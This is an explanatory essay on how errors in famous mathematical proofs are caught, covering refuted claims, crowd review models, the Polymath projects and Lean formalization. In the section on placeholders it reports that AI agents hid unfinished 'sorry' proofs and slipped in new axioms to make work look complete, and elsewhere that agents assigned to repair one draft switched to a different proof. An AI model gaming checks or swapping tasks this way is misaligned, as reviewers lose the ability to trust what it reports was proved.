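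Norbert Blum's attempted proof that P ≠ NP concerned circuits, which compute with AND, OR and NOT gates. Mathematicians already had a method for showing that some functions need enormous circuits if NOT gates are forbidden, and Blum claimed that it also works when they are allowed. Within days, readers pointed to a function that Éva Tardos had described in the 1980s. The method shows that this function needs enormous circuits without NOT gates, but small circuits with NOT gates are known to compute it. Blum's argument would have implied that no such small circuits exist, so it had to be wrong. Scott Aaronson had signaled on his blog that he expected a refutation by the end of the week.

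In all four cases, someone found the error without verifying the whole proof. Tardos's function served as a counterexample, as *k*-XORSAT had in 2010, and Connes knew from his own attempts where the step to all primes becomes difficult. The authors also helped by making their arguments specific enough to refute and by conceding when someone refuted them.

Michael Atiyah's 2018 claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis was harder to check. Atiyah, a winner of the Fields Medal and the Abel Prize, announced a "simple proof", as quoted by Amit (2018) in *Famed mathematician claims proof of 160-year-old Riemann hypothesis*. According to Popular Science's *A British mathematician thinks he’s cracked a secret worth a million bucks*, experts had difficulty evaluating the five-page write-up because it relied heavily on another paper that was not yet published. Most of those who commented were sceptical.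 The table omits this claim because the argument was hardly developed enough to contain a single decisive error.

Putting drafts online probably helped too. *Has the “P not NP” problem been solved?* (experimentalmath.info, 2010) quotes John Markoff of *The New York Times*, who reported that, according to researchers, people had previously argued over such proofs at colloquiums, which everyone had to attend in person at a set time.

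### Masullo's draft

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the AI model Claude. A few hours later Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo aims to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the same claim to a larger family of functions. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) wrote that the work was "all human, with no AI", and that it was "so far looking good" after months of study by Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford. Vakil had hoped to give Masullo a year at Stanford to polish the text before announcing it.

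Torres (2026) writes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that about eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added a note that several people had reported problems "identified with the assistance of different AI models".

That is the shortest time in the table, but some of the problems were not hard to find. APPSO, a Chinese technology outlet, described several the next day. On page 514, the section that should assemble the pieces of the argument consists of a heading and a footnote, "Include section." Chapter 13, which should derive the hypothesis from everything before it, is two pages long. One of its theorems introduces a number field and then breaks off. Another has a title but no statement, although Chapter 14 relies on it. The draft also has 17 references that point to "??" instead of a result.

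Other problems take some mathematics to see. Like Li, Masullo is trying to extend Connes's formula from finitely many primes to all of them. He cuts the calculation into pieces and argues that all but finitely many primes contribute nothing, but the theorem that asserts this contains a variable *v* that its statement never specifies. APPSO also reports that a reader on the forum LessWrong went through the draft with AI tools and judged that the first six chapters were mostly complete and might be a real contribution. The reader also concluded that the step to all primes was missing, and that this step is by itself almost equivalent to the hypothesis.

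The episode shows that readers with AI tools can go through 940 pages of specialist mathematics in eight hours and find real problems. It does not show that AI models outdid Conrad, an expert who had spent months on the manuscript and may have known of everything they found. He and Masullo already knew that there were scattered gaps, according to 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026).

AI reviews of a proof may also exaggerate its errors. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on a number theory blog, Persiflage (2026) mentions receiving several AI analyses that pointed to "serious" errors in a draft proof. Persiflage did not take them at face value, because ChatGPT often treats easily fixed errors as serious, but still doubted the proof.

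In late November 2026 the draft was neither accepted nor refuted. *Dueling Proofs and the Pace of Real Peer Review* (Number 10, 2026) quotes Conrad's description of it as "undergoing major revision". *12年手寫940頁 人類版黎曼證明遭挑錯* (羅, 2026) summarizes what the mathematical physicist John Baez found when he discussed the draft on November 22. Masullo says that the text is nowhere near ready to submit and that the last chapters still contain quite a few errors. Baez thinks the approach is worth understanding even if it fails. He also noticed that some AI agents assigned to repair the gaps had switched partway through to the proof by Alpöge and Claude. Such a repair would establish the theorem without showing that Masullo's method works.

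### Errors that took months or years

Katz found the gap in Wiles's proof about two months after Wiles announced it. The review was unusually thorough, with six referees each checking part of the manuscript instead of the usual one referee checking all of it.

László Babai announced an algorithm for graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. He claimed that its running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial. Experts around the world studied the result, and for more than a year nobody reported a serious error. Then Harald Helfgott, who was preparing a detailed exposition for a seminar in Paris, found that one recursive step did not shrink the problem as quickly as Babai had claimed. On January 4, 2017, Babai announced a weaker bound, which was still a large improvement on earlier algorithms. Five days later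 he had repaired the step and restored the original claim.

Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky claimed in 1991 that a certain kind of algebraic structure could describe all the shapes studied in homotopy theory, up to continuous deformation. Seven years later, in 1998, Carlos Simpson argued that this structure cannot describe a shape built from the ordinary sphere. But Simpson did not identify the false step in the 1991 proof, so it was unclear which of the two papers was wrong. Kapranov and Voevodsky had considered a similar objection and decided that it did not apply. Voevodsky, a Fields Medalist, wrote in a 2014 essay that he did not recognize that the theorem was false until the fall of 2013, fifteen years after Simpson's paper.

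Mathematicians still disagree about whether Shinichi Mochizuki has proved the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of *a*, *b* and *c* when *a* + *b* = *c*. In 2012 he posted four papers, totaling more than 500 pages, that used a theory and vocabulary he had developed himself. Gerd Faltings, a Fields Medalist, gave up trying to read them. An article from Wellesley College quotes his complaint that with a good idea "you also have to be able to explain it to others". Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week with Mochizuki in Kyoto in 2018 and then reported that the proof of one statement, Corollary 3.12, had a gap that no small change could close. Mochizuki replied that they had wrongly treated distinct copies of certain objects as the same. His institute's journal published the papers in 2021, but this persuaded few mathematicians outside his circle.

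Several other readers had already got stuck at Corollary 3.12, so experts knew roughly where the trouble was well before 2018, but they had no way to settle whether it was an error. Anyone with the right training could follow the objections to the claims by Li, Nelson and Blum in an afternoon. A newcomer to the abc dispute would first have to learn the theory, and the two sides disagree about what learning it involves.

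Most of the quick refutations were of arguments whose whole strategy could not work. An expert who knows the obstacles around a famous problem can recognize such a strategy from a summary. Babai's strategy was sound, and so was most of Wiles's, so no general test would have given a reader reason to reject their proofs. Someone had to work through the details to find the error. An ordinary wrong paper by a competent specialist is probably more like these two, so the fastest times in the table are a poor guide to how long its errors would go unnoticed.

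### Claims and errors missing from the record

All ten claims in the table attracted expert readers, but most claims about famous problems do not. Davlatov (2016) argued in *A proof of the fallibility of the Riemann hypothesis* that the hypothesis is false, and the manuscript had reached its eighteenth version by March 2026. Abe argued in *A rigorous proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that it is true, and that manuscript was on version 26 by July. At least one of the papers must be wrong because their conclusions contradict each other, but knowing this does little to help a reader find the error.

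The web page *Proposed (dis)proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis* lists many more attempts and suggests that lecturers have students look for the errors, since otherwise nobody may ever consider the attempts seriously. One attempt, by F. I. Moxley, appeared in June 2018 and is listed with a rebuttal from 2019. The Aperiodical says that many mathematicians pay little attention to claimed proofs of the hypothesis. Experts do sometimes check them, as Alex Kontorovich did with one by Kumar Eswaran after it received media coverage.

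Experts choose what to read by the author's reputation, the endorsement of colleagues and the look of the text. Persiflage objected to Vakil's post because it implied that the president of the American Mathematical Society endorsed Masullo's draft. These signals save much time, but they can fail. An expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that Alpöge's explanatory note "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. Without the code, experts might not have read a correct proof of a famous problem.

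The table also leaves out errors that nobody has found, which affects recent years most. An error made in 2010 that takes as long to surface as Dulac's did won't be found until 2068. The long delays we know about therefore tend to come from old papers, and recent errors look quicker to catch than they are.

Nobody has a reliable error rate for the ordinary mathematical literature. In 1935 the Belgian mathematician Maurice Lecat published a catalogue of about 500 errors by more than 300 mathematicians, many of them famous, but a catalogue of errors doesn't give a rate. Leslie Lamport wrote in *How to Write a Proof* (1995) that anecdotal evidence suggests as many as a third of papers in mathematics journals contain mistakes, including incorrect theorems. A remark often attributed to a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews* is that about half of proofs are incomplete or faulty, but most of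 the theorems are essentially true. These two guesses measure different things. If proofs with repairable gaps count as faulty, the share of faulty proofs could be very high without many theorems being false.

Counting printed corrections would not show how reliably experts catch errors, because a field with few corrections might have careful authors or inattentive readers. It would be better to have specialists reread a random sample of papers line by line. At ten hours per paper, a sample of a hundred would take 1,000 hours of expert time, and the specialists would still miss some errors.

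### What more readers can add

How many errors a crowd should miss depends on how good its members are and how much they have in common. Suppose that a proof contains one error and that each reader has a probability *q* of finding it. If *n* readers work independently, each misses it with probability 1 − *q*, so the probability that all of them miss it is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

A group of fairly unreliable readers can be quite reliable. With *q* = 0.1, a single reader misses the error 90% of the time, but ten readers all miss it only about 35% of the time, and thirty readers about 4%.

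Here *n* is the number of people who read the faulty passage with some care, which is easy to overestimate. If thirty people take part but only three study the page with the error, the group misses it 73% of the time (0.9³). The probability *q* also depends on what a reader is doing. Katz missed the gap in Wiles's proof as a listener but found it as a referee. Helfgott found Babai's error because he meant to explain every step to an audience.

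The larger problem is the assumption of independence. Mathematicians in one field have read the same textbooks and trust the same lemmas, so a step that looks obviously right to one of them probably looks right to the others. Suppose that 10% of errors rest on an assumption that every available reader shares, so that nobody will find them. Call this share *s*. If each reader finds any other error with probability *r*, the group misses a fraction

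*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

This never falls below *s*, however large *n* becomes. Setting *r* to 1/9 keeps the comparison fair, because a single reader still finds 10% of errors overall. Thirty readers then miss almost 13% of errors, three times as many as before, and increasing the number of readers to a hundred barely reduces that share.

Readers can also miss more errors than the simple formula predicts because some errors are harder to see, even if the readers don't share a blind spot. Suppose that half of all errors are easy, with a 19% chance that any given reader finds each one, and half are hard, with a 1% chance. The average is again 10%, but thirty readers miss 37% of the errors, nearly all of them hard ones.

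| Readers | Independent, every error equally hard | 10% of errors invisible to everyone | Half the errors easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% missed | 90% missed | 90% missed |
| 10 | 35% | 38% | 51% |
| 30 | 4% | 13% | 37% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 10% | 18% |

All three columns start at 90%, so we could not learn which one applies by testing readers one at a time. The numbers are only illustrations, since nobody has measured *q* or *s* for mathematicians.

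In at least one case, many good readers missed the same error. In the early 1990s Voevodsky wrote a paper that became part of the foundation of motivic cohomology, a theory connecting algebra with topology. Mathematicians studied it in seminars and built on it for years. Around 1999, while lecturing on the material, Voevodsky found that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not be saved as stated, though a weaker version was enough. He concluded that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if a trusted author wrote it and it resembles arguments known to be correct. If thirty independent readers had each had a 10% chance of finding the error (*q* = 0.1), there would have been a 96% chance that at least one of them found it. Either his readers had a much smaller *q*, or they were not independent because they trusted him in the same places.

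The overlap between the errors that different groups of readers find can be used to estimate roughly how many remain. Suppose that one group finds 8 errors and a second, working separately, finds 6, of which 4 are the same. The second group found half of the first group's errors, so if the groups are independent, its 6 errors are probably about half of the total, which would be about 12. Together the groups have found 10, leaving about 2. But groups with shared assumptions will find and miss the same errors, so their lists will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low.

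More readers also produce more false alarms. If each of thirty readers has a 10% chance of reporting a nonexistent error, the chance of at least one false alarm is 96%, and the average number is three. Somebody has to examine each report, and that work grows in proportion to the number of readers, while each additional reader helps less. Readers from another field, or people who try to construct a counterexample instead of following the proof, are more useful than more readers of the same kind because they are less likely to share the assumption that hid the error. Simpson, for example, found that the theorem of Kapranov and Voevodsky was false without finding the false step in its proof.

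## What the Polymath projects show about dividing work among many people

A group of readers is likely to catch an error only if enough of them read the passage containing it. When a proof is too long for each reader to read in full, the group has to divide it. The best public record of mathematicians dividing work comes from the Polymath projects, which Timothy Gowers started in 2009. Their main purpose was to solve problems, but participants in the eighth project also worked through a major new proof while trying to improve it.

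### Gowers's experiment

In January 2009 Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a problem that does not split naturally into many small tasks. The physicist Michael Nielsen quotes Gowers's reasons for thinking it might at length in *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?* A larger group is more likely to include someone who has a lucky idea. Its members also know different things, so one of them may see immediately that a proposed lemma is false, while someone working alone might take weeks to discover this.

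Gowers asked for short comments and welcomed ideas that were half-formed or wrong. He asked anyone tempted to spend two weeks alone on a question to first explain to the group why it looked answerable. He wanted technical work presented as a module, a short statement that others could use without understanding its proof. Any resulting paper would appear under a collective pseudonym, with a link to the whole discussion. The dated comments would show who had contributed what, which gave people a reason to post an idea before someone else did.

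For the first project, Polymath1, Gowers chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which is about strings of length *n* made from a fixed set of symbols, such as 1, 2 and 3. A "combinatorial line" is the set of strings produced by taking a string with a wildcard *x* in one or more places and replacing every *x* with each symbol in turn. For example, 1*x*3*x* produces the line 1131, 1232 and 1333. According to the theorem, the largest share of all strings that a set can include without containing a complete line shrinks toward zero as *n* grows. The only known proof, from 1991, was difficult and used tools from another field. Gowers wanted an elementary proof for three symbols, or an explanation of why his approach was unlikely to give one.

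Gowers opened the discussion on February 1 with 38 brief observations. Four days later, Terence Tao began a parallel discussion of short strings on his own blog. On March 10, Gowers announced that he was confident the group had proved the theorem for any number of symbols. According to Nielsen's *Introduction to the Polymath Project and "Density Hales-Jewett and Moser Numbers"*, this took 37 days, during which 27 people wrote about 800 mathematical comments containing 170,000 words. Writing the paper took about another six months.

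Other counts of the contributors vary widely. *How to build the global mathematics brain* (Aron, 2011) gives 39 people and 1,228 comments. A design study, *an analysis of polymath 1*, counts 133 people over 112 days. *The Polymath project* (Nielsen, 2009) counts 23 people credited with notable contributions on the project's timeline, and quotes Gowers as saying that the number "settled down to a handful", all of whom he knew personally. The larger counts cover a longer period or include people who wrote only a comment or two. By any of these counts, the group was large for mathematics, where Gowers took one to three authors as the norm, but it was not the mass collaboration he had imagined.

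Even this number of people produced more than 20 comments a day. According to Barany (2010), in *[B]ut this is blog maths and we’re free to make up conventions*, they kept track of them by numbering the comments, splitting the discussion into threads with separate ranges of numbers, and collecting background material on a wiki. After about a hundred comments, Gowers or Tao would summarize a thread and turn its loose ideas into mathematical statements. Barany thinks that the project separated promising ideas from the rest mainly through the two men's running assessments.

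### Polymath8: checking a proof by improving it

In May 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known mathematician at the University of New Hampshire, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million. Nobody had proved this for any fixed number before. The twin prime conjecture is that the number can be as low as 2.

Ten participants and observers describe what followed in *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014). Tao was skeptical of the first rumors, because many claimed proofs of the twin prime conjecture had failed and Zhang had published little for a decade. But *Annals of Mathematics* had refereed and accepted the paper before the public reading began. Tao took the result seriously once he learned this and heard some details of the argument.

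Zhang's proof uses sets of whole numbers called admissible tuples. A tuple is admissible if, for every prime *p*, its members leave fewer than *p* different remainders when divided by *p*. For example, (0, 2, 6) is admissible, but (0, 2, 4) is not, because its members leave all three possible remainders when divided by 3. One of *n*, *n* + 2 and *n* + 4 is therefore always a multiple of 3, so the three are almost never all prime.

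Zhang proved that if an admissible tuple has enough members, then for infinitely many *n*, adding *n* to each member produces at least two primes. Those primes differ by no more than the tuple's width, which is the difference between its largest and smallest members. Zhang's proof needed a tuple with *k* = 3,500,000 members, and he constructed one less than 70 million wide. Mathematicians could lower this bound by proving the result for a smaller *k* or by finding a narrower tuple with the same *k*. Zhang's paper left the problem of lowering the bound open.

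People began with the easy improvements. After Scott Morrison's May 30 blog post attracted a stream of others, they agreed to turn the discussion into a Polymath project.

| *k* | Bound on the gap | What people changed |
|---|---|---|
| 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 | Zhang's original proof |
| 3,500,000 | 63,374,611 | Mark Lewko replaced one crude estimate |
| 3,500,000 | 59,470,640 | Morrison found a narrower tuple by computer |
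| 2,947,442 | 48,112,378 | Participants optimized the numbers that determine *k* |
| 34,429 | about 390,000 | They found the best choice of a function in the proof |
| 26,024 | about 280,000 | They corrected and used a preprint by János Pintz |
| 632 | 4,680 | They improved the estimates of how primes are distributed |

The early gains required reading only the first two pages of a paper of more than fifty. To go further, participants had to understand the rest, and by mid-June they had formed five groups:

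1. One group improved two estimates of how evenly primes are distributed, which Zhang called Type I and Type II.
2. Another worked on the Type III estimate, which relied on more exotic mathematics.
3. A third combined the estimates into a single result about primes.
4. A fourth used that result to find a smaller *k*.
5. The last searched for narrow tuples with *k* members.

Tao compared this to a factory production line. Each group passed its advances to the next, and for several weeks the bound improved daily. People in the last group needed to know only the number *k*. Andrew Sutherland, a researcher at MIT, joined because the search for narrow tuples suited his experience with algorithms, although the rest of Zhang's techniques were well outside his area. By the end of June, a few lines of code and a database of tuples could turn any better estimate into a new bound.

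This was also a demanding way to check Zhang's proof, because to improve a step, someone has to know exactly what it must prove and where the original argument is wasteful. Four specialists replaced Zhang's treatment of the Type III estimate with a simpler one that gave better numbers. By the second week of June, "a couple of us", in Tao's words, had finished reading the whole paper.

Participants caught one another's mistakes as they went. They corrected typos in Tao's explanatory posts and arithmetic errors in Pintz's preprint. Gergely Harcos, who liked to check every line, was "an early referee for the project", but also posted several proofs of an inequality that turned out to be false. Pace Nielsen realized that a construction the group was attempting would contradict the parity barrier, a known limit on the methods they were using. This was a reason to reject an argument without finding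 the false step, as with *k*-XORSAT in 2010.

In the fall of 2013 James Maynard, a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, reduced the bound to 600 with a simpler method that did not need Zhang's new estimates. Tao had independently reached similar conclusions. Maynard's proof confirmed in a different way that the gaps are bounded, but it could not confirm the estimates because it didn't use them. The better evidence for the estimates is that Polymath8 reworked and strengthened them. Maynard then joined a second phase of the project. *Bounded gaps between primes* (Green, 2014) gives the bound in February 2014 as 252. By May it was 246, and that theorem has had a formal proof since 2026.

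The paper on the first phase was 163 pages long, about three times the length of Zhang's. Participants drafted its sections in parallel, and none had needed to understand the whole argument during the research. Wouter Castryck, who had worked on tuples, found it "somewhat uncomfortable" to be a coauthor without following every detail.

Emmanuel Kowalski, one of the four specialists, planned a quick review but ended up checking every line of the paper and recalculating every numerical constant. He found one minor mistake, and no constant had to change. The journal's referees then found a few more slips that he had missed. Kowalski thought the number of errors was exceptionally small and gave much of the credit to Tao's guidance. He warned that a paper this long could have serious problems if its authors were loosely organized and did not master every part. This is one expert's judgment, and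 no similar paper written without such a leader exists for comparison.

### Who did the work

Cranshaw and Kittur (2011), in *The polymath project*, traced how comments in Polymath1 related to one another and ranked them by their importance to the final proof. A small percentage of participants wrote most of the content, but almost everyone contributed something influential. Gowers and Tao wrote the most and were among the most highly rated. Aron reports that some people who made only a few comments had a large effect, and that the importance of a contribution did not depend on academic seniority.

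Participation was just as uneven in later projects. Polymath1, 4, 5, 8 and 15, which all led to publications, had between 57 and 199 contributors each. In four of them, the most active 10% of contributors wrote about 80% of the posts, while in Polymath4 the most active 20% wrote that share.

The difficulty of the problems may explain part of this. Tao also ran "mini-polymaths", in which a group worked on a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad and always solved it within 48 hours. Kloumann, Tan and colleagues found in *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems* that activity was substantially more concentrated in the research projects than in these contests, even though dozens of people took part in both.

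Counting the posts that introduced mathematical terms others then used gives a better indication of the value of people's contributions than counting all their posts, although a wrong idea can also introduce terms that others repeat. By this measure, the most active participants in Polymath 1, 4 and 8 produced more than their share of influential posts, while in Polymath5 occasional participants did.

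Non-experts have difficulty picking out the important comments. Kloumann and colleagues took comments that participants had marked as highlights and tested whether others could recognize them. Their best algorithms did better than chance and about as well as graduate students in applied mathematics.

Larger groups also create much more to read. Across the five published projects, the number of posts per day grew roughly as the number of active participants to the power 1.46, so days with twice as many participants had about 2.8 times as many posts. If everyone reads everything, doubling the participants multiplies the total reading by about 5.5, because there are also twice as many readers. The extra people did not necessarily cause all the extra posts, since exciting news may have attracted both, but the posts take time to read either way. In *Strength in numbers* (Ball, 2014), Gowers recalls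 that just keeping up with Polymath1 took a commitment that few people could make.

### Did two famous mathematicians carry the projects?

A skeptic could say that the projects show what two exceptional mathematicians with popular blogs can do, and tell us little about crowds.

Ball reports that by early 2014 Gowers and Tao had started all but two of the nine Polymath projects. Cranshaw thought their status attracted collaborators, including graduate students who would not normally get to work with them. In *Dream Teams* (Browne), Gowers says that a project tends to need an organizer with a high profile on social media, which limits the number of projects. Some participants in Polymath1 were amateurs, but most had advanced training.

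But people outside the core also supplied ideas that the leaders lacked. Jason Dyer, a mathematics teacher in Arizona, could not follow all the advanced arguments in Polymath1. His work on a puzzle about removing coins from a triangular grid led to a significant contribution to the final proof, though not in the way he had expected. In Polymath8, Pintz and the Type III specialists brought improvements from outside. Philippe Michel, one of those specialists, thinks the specialists would probably never have published their improvements without the project.

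Tao says that a discussion needs a moderator willing to spend the time to keep it coherent, but that the moderator need not be a leading mathematician. This is hard to test because Gowers and Tao, who did the organizing, were also famous. But fame was clearly not enough. In November 2013 Gowers launched Polymath9, on three conjectures related to P versus NP. It had achieved little when Pavel Pudlák proved that one of the statements Gowers hoped to refute was true, which closed off the approach.

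### Dividing a review

The work in Polymath8 divided well because each group handed the next a precise result. Reviewers can divide a proof in the same way if its lemmas are precise and self-contained. One person can check a lemma while another recalculates the constants and a third looks for counterexamples. A large group is also good at finding earlier work. Soon after Polymath8 participants solved an optimization problem using Bessel functions, someone pointed out that others had already solved it.

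Dividing a proof among readers leaves fewer people to check each part, so an error is more likely to be missed. Suppose that twenty people each have an independent 10% chance of finding an error in whatever they read. If all of them read the whole proof, they miss the error 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If they split it into five parts with four readers each, they do a fifth of the work but miss the error 66% of the time (0.9⁴). To bring that back down to 12%, each reader would need a 41% chance of finding it. Specialists who choose the part they know best may be that much better than general readers, but nobody has measured this.

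Some errors also lie between the parts. The fatal error in Deolalikar's argument was that its two halves needed different definitions of the number of parameters. One group could have checked the logic and another the physics without either noticing the mismatch. The five groups in Polymath8 had only four connections between them, and exchanged a single number at the last one. But if each of a proof's five parts can depend on any other, there are ten pairs to compare. Someone has to keep the whole argument in mind, as Kowalski did for the 163-page paper, to check that each lemma proves exactly what a later section uses.

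Gowers came to think that this need for an overview was the main reason Polymath1 stayed small. He had not foreseen that "one must understand the big picture" even to make a small contribution. Nielsen responded by pointing to open-source bug trackers, where a newcomer can pick up one narrow problem without following everything else. Lean projects now organize work in a similar way. A list of open objections could partly serve the same purpose for an ordinary written proof, and the wiki in 2010 came close to being such a list.

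### Why most projects lost their volunteers

Between three and six of the sixteen Polymath projects led to published papers. Browne counts three, and higher counts include projects such as Polymath 5, which failed to solve the Erdős discrepancy problem by 2012. Tao solved it in 2015, partly with ideas from the project. In 2014 Gil Kalai, who ran some of the projects, judged that Polymath 2, 6 and 9 had never really got started.

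The most common obstacle seems to have been mathematical. Tao says that a group tends to collect the known techniques, work out why each one fails, add a few speculative ideas, and then get stuck. Attention and the number of participants then drop. This should be less of a problem for reviewing, because checking a proof does not usually require a new idea, though repairing a gap may.

Other reasons apply to reviewing at least as much. Organizing is exhausting: the first phase of Polymath8 took several months of Tao's time, and he shelved a long-term project of his own. Credit is also uncertain. Maynard and Pace Nielsen, neither of whom had a permanent position, accepted that hiring or tenure committees might give them little credit for their work. They at least had a new theorem to show, whereas someone who checks another person's proof and finds it correct usually has no result to show.

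Polymath8 also had an unusually good way to keep people interested. Tao kept returning because ten minutes of effort might briefly win him the "world record" for prime gaps, and Castryck called the search for smaller numbers addictive. A review has no such score, so someone who spends a week checking thirty pages and finds no errors has little to report, even though the proof is now more trustworthy.

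## How a proof assistant checks a proof, and what formalization has cost and caught

When people divide a proof among themselves, each part gets fewer readers, and nobody may notice that two parts use a term differently. A proof assistant checks every part equally closely and lets one part use a lemma only in the exact form that another part proved. But someone has to write the proof in much more detail than mathematicians usually do. Until 2025, writing the proof of a major theorem this way took experts months or years. By October 2026, AI systems could do it for some research papers in two days.

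### A small theorem in Lean

This Lean code defines doubling, then proves that if a natural number is less than 3, its double is less than 6.

```
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n

theorem double_small (n : Nat) (h : n < 3) : double n < 6 := by
  have h2 : n + n < 3 + 3 := Nat.add_lt_add h h
  exact h2
```

The first line is a definition. `Nat` is Lean's name for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The line that begins with `theorem` is the statement that double *n* < 6 for any number *n*, given the assumption *h* that *n* < 3.

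The last two lines are the proof script, a list of instructions for building the proof. By the library theorem `Nat.add_lt_add`, if *a* < *b* and *c* < *d*, then *a* + *c* < *b* + *d*. The script applies this theorem with *h* as both assumptions, names the result `h2`, and uses `h2` as the proof.

Lean runs the script to produce a proof term, a single expression that records the whole proof. Apart from some bookkeeping, the term here is

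```
fun n h => Nat.add_lt_add h h
```

This is a function. Given a number *n* and a proof that *n* < 3, it returns a proof that double *n* < 6. Lean treats each statement as a type, like the types that programming languages use to tell numbers from text, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. To check a proof, Lean therefore only has to check that a term has the right type. This is the job of the kernel, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects proofs:

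1. The assumption *h* proves *n* < 3, so in the library theorem *a* and *c* are both *n*, and *b* and *d* are both 3.
2. The term therefore proves *n* + *n* < 3 + 3.
3. The statement claims that double *n* < 6. By definition double *n* is *n* + *n*, and 3 + 3 is 6.
4. The two inequalities are the same, so the kernel accepts the proof.

If the author changes the 6 in the statement to 5, the statement is still true, because a natural number below 3 is at most 2 and its double is at most 4. But the kernel rejects the original proof, which shows only that the double is less than 6. If the author changes the 6 to 4, the statement is false for *n* = 2, and no script should be able to produce a term that the kernel accepts.

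Longer scripts often call programs that search for steps. One of them, `omega`, handles inequalities between whole numbers and could have found the main step here. Such programs are large and can have bugs, but if a bug in `omega` produces a bad term, the kernel rejects it. The kernel also rejects bad terms from a careless volunteer or an AI model. Users have to trust only the kernel, so its designers keep it small. In HOL Light, an older proof assistant, it is a few hundred lines long. Kernels can have bugs too, so some projects also check their proofs with a second, independently written kernel.

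### Axioms and placeholders

Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Mathlib, Lean's main library, relies on three standard ones. The first makes logically equivalent statements equal, the second provides an element of any collection known not to be empty, and the third concerns grouping related objects. Anyone can add another axiom, and a false one, such as 1 = 2, would make every statement provable. Lean therefore has a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem, including those used by the lemmas it depends on.

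The word `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts it with a warning, so people can state a lemma, use it elsewhere and prove it later. A theorem may therefore look finished but depend indirectly on a lemma that contains `sorry`. Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, found that AI agents sometimes hid `sorry` behind helper lemmas or put new axioms deep in the code, and found subtler hiding places when the reviewing became stricter. A program can find both by following every dependency, which is much easier than finding a subtle mistake in prose.

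### How long formal proofs are

The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the ordinary written proof. It is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, who designed one of the first systems for checking proofs by computer in the late 1960s. Around 2000, the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk compared compressed files of formal and ordinary proofs and found a typical factor of about 4.

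AI-written proofs can be far longer. In *Autoformalization is now very easy* (2026), the mathematician Scott Armstrong lists a 145-page paper that became 270,000 lines of Lean, a factor of about 47 at 40 lines to a page. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal et al., 2026) describes turning a 500-page textbook into 130,000 lines, a factor of only 6.5. A textbook usually proves most of what it needs, while a research paper cites earlier results. If those results are missing from Mathlib, someone has to formalize them too, and the extra code raises the paper's factor.

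### Blueprints

The leaders of a formalization project usually divide the work by writing a blueprint, a detailed version of the proof in ordinary mathematics. It breaks the proof into small lemmas and includes a graph of their dependencies. Someone states each lemma in Lean, with the placeholder `sorry` where the proof should go. Volunteers then claim lemmas and replace the placeholders with proofs. They can work in any order, because a later lemma can use an earlier one that nobody has proved yet.

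Participants do not have to trust one another's proofs, because the kernel checks every part in full. The leaders still have to check the definitions and the main statement themselves.

A blueprint also lets people contribute without understanding the whole proof, which Timothy Gowers had found very hard to arrange in Polymath1. Alex Kontorovich led a project to formalize the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers. The Simons Foundation reports that software engineers worked on its lemmas for a few hours at weekends. In June 2025 the foundation brought 57 early-career researchers to New York for a workshop. Participants finished the remaining lemmas in five eight-hour days, and Kontorovich then added the last step.

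### What the main projects found

| Theorem | Start | Finish | People | Problems found in the written proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture (Flyspeck) | January 2003 | August 2014 | Thomas Hales and 21 coauthors | Errors and gaps, all repaired |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | December 2020 | July 2022 | Johan Commelin and about 25 others | Small slips |
| Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa | November 2023 | December 2023 | Terence Tao and volunteers | Small slips |
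| Sphere packing in 8 dimensions | March 2024 | February 2026 | Sidharth Hariharan, Maryna Viazovska and colleagues, with AI | Small slips |
| Equational Theories Project | September 2024 | April 2025 | Tao and dozens of volunteers | No earlier proof to check |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Imperial College London) | October 2024 | Funded to September 2029 | Kevin Buzzard and volunteers | A false step in a background paper, repaired |
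| Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | August 7, 2026 | August 17, 2026 | Claude agents | None reported |

Hales started Flyspeck because the referees could not fully check his proof about packing equal spheres. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, says the project took ten years. According to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), a computer can check the main statement in about five hours, not counting three large calculations. One of these, a list of nearly a thousand inequalities, took about 5,000 processor-hours. While the formal work was still going on, the group published corrections to the original proof in *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009), but none of the errors was fatal to the proof.

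Peter Scholze, a critic of Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, asked for the Liquid Tensor Experiment because he had doubts about a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. The theorem was needed for a new way of combining analysis with algebra. Scholze thought it might be his most important, but suspected that nobody else had read the details. By May 2021 the group had formalized the part that worried him most and found only minor imprecisions. Commelin also found a simpler substitute for one of the technical ingredients.

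Formalizing the proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture took only about three weeks. Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Tao had just proved the conjecture, which in its simplest case concerns strings of 0s and 1s added digit by digit without carrying. If adding pairs of strings from a set produces at most *K* times as many strings as the set contains, then at most 2*K*¹² shifted copies of some subspace no larger than the set will cover the set. A mathematician named Liao later improved the exponent from 12 to 11 by changing one parameter in the proof from 1/9 to 1/8. As Lee explains, a formal proof makes such changes easier to check because the proof assistant marks every step that no longer works.

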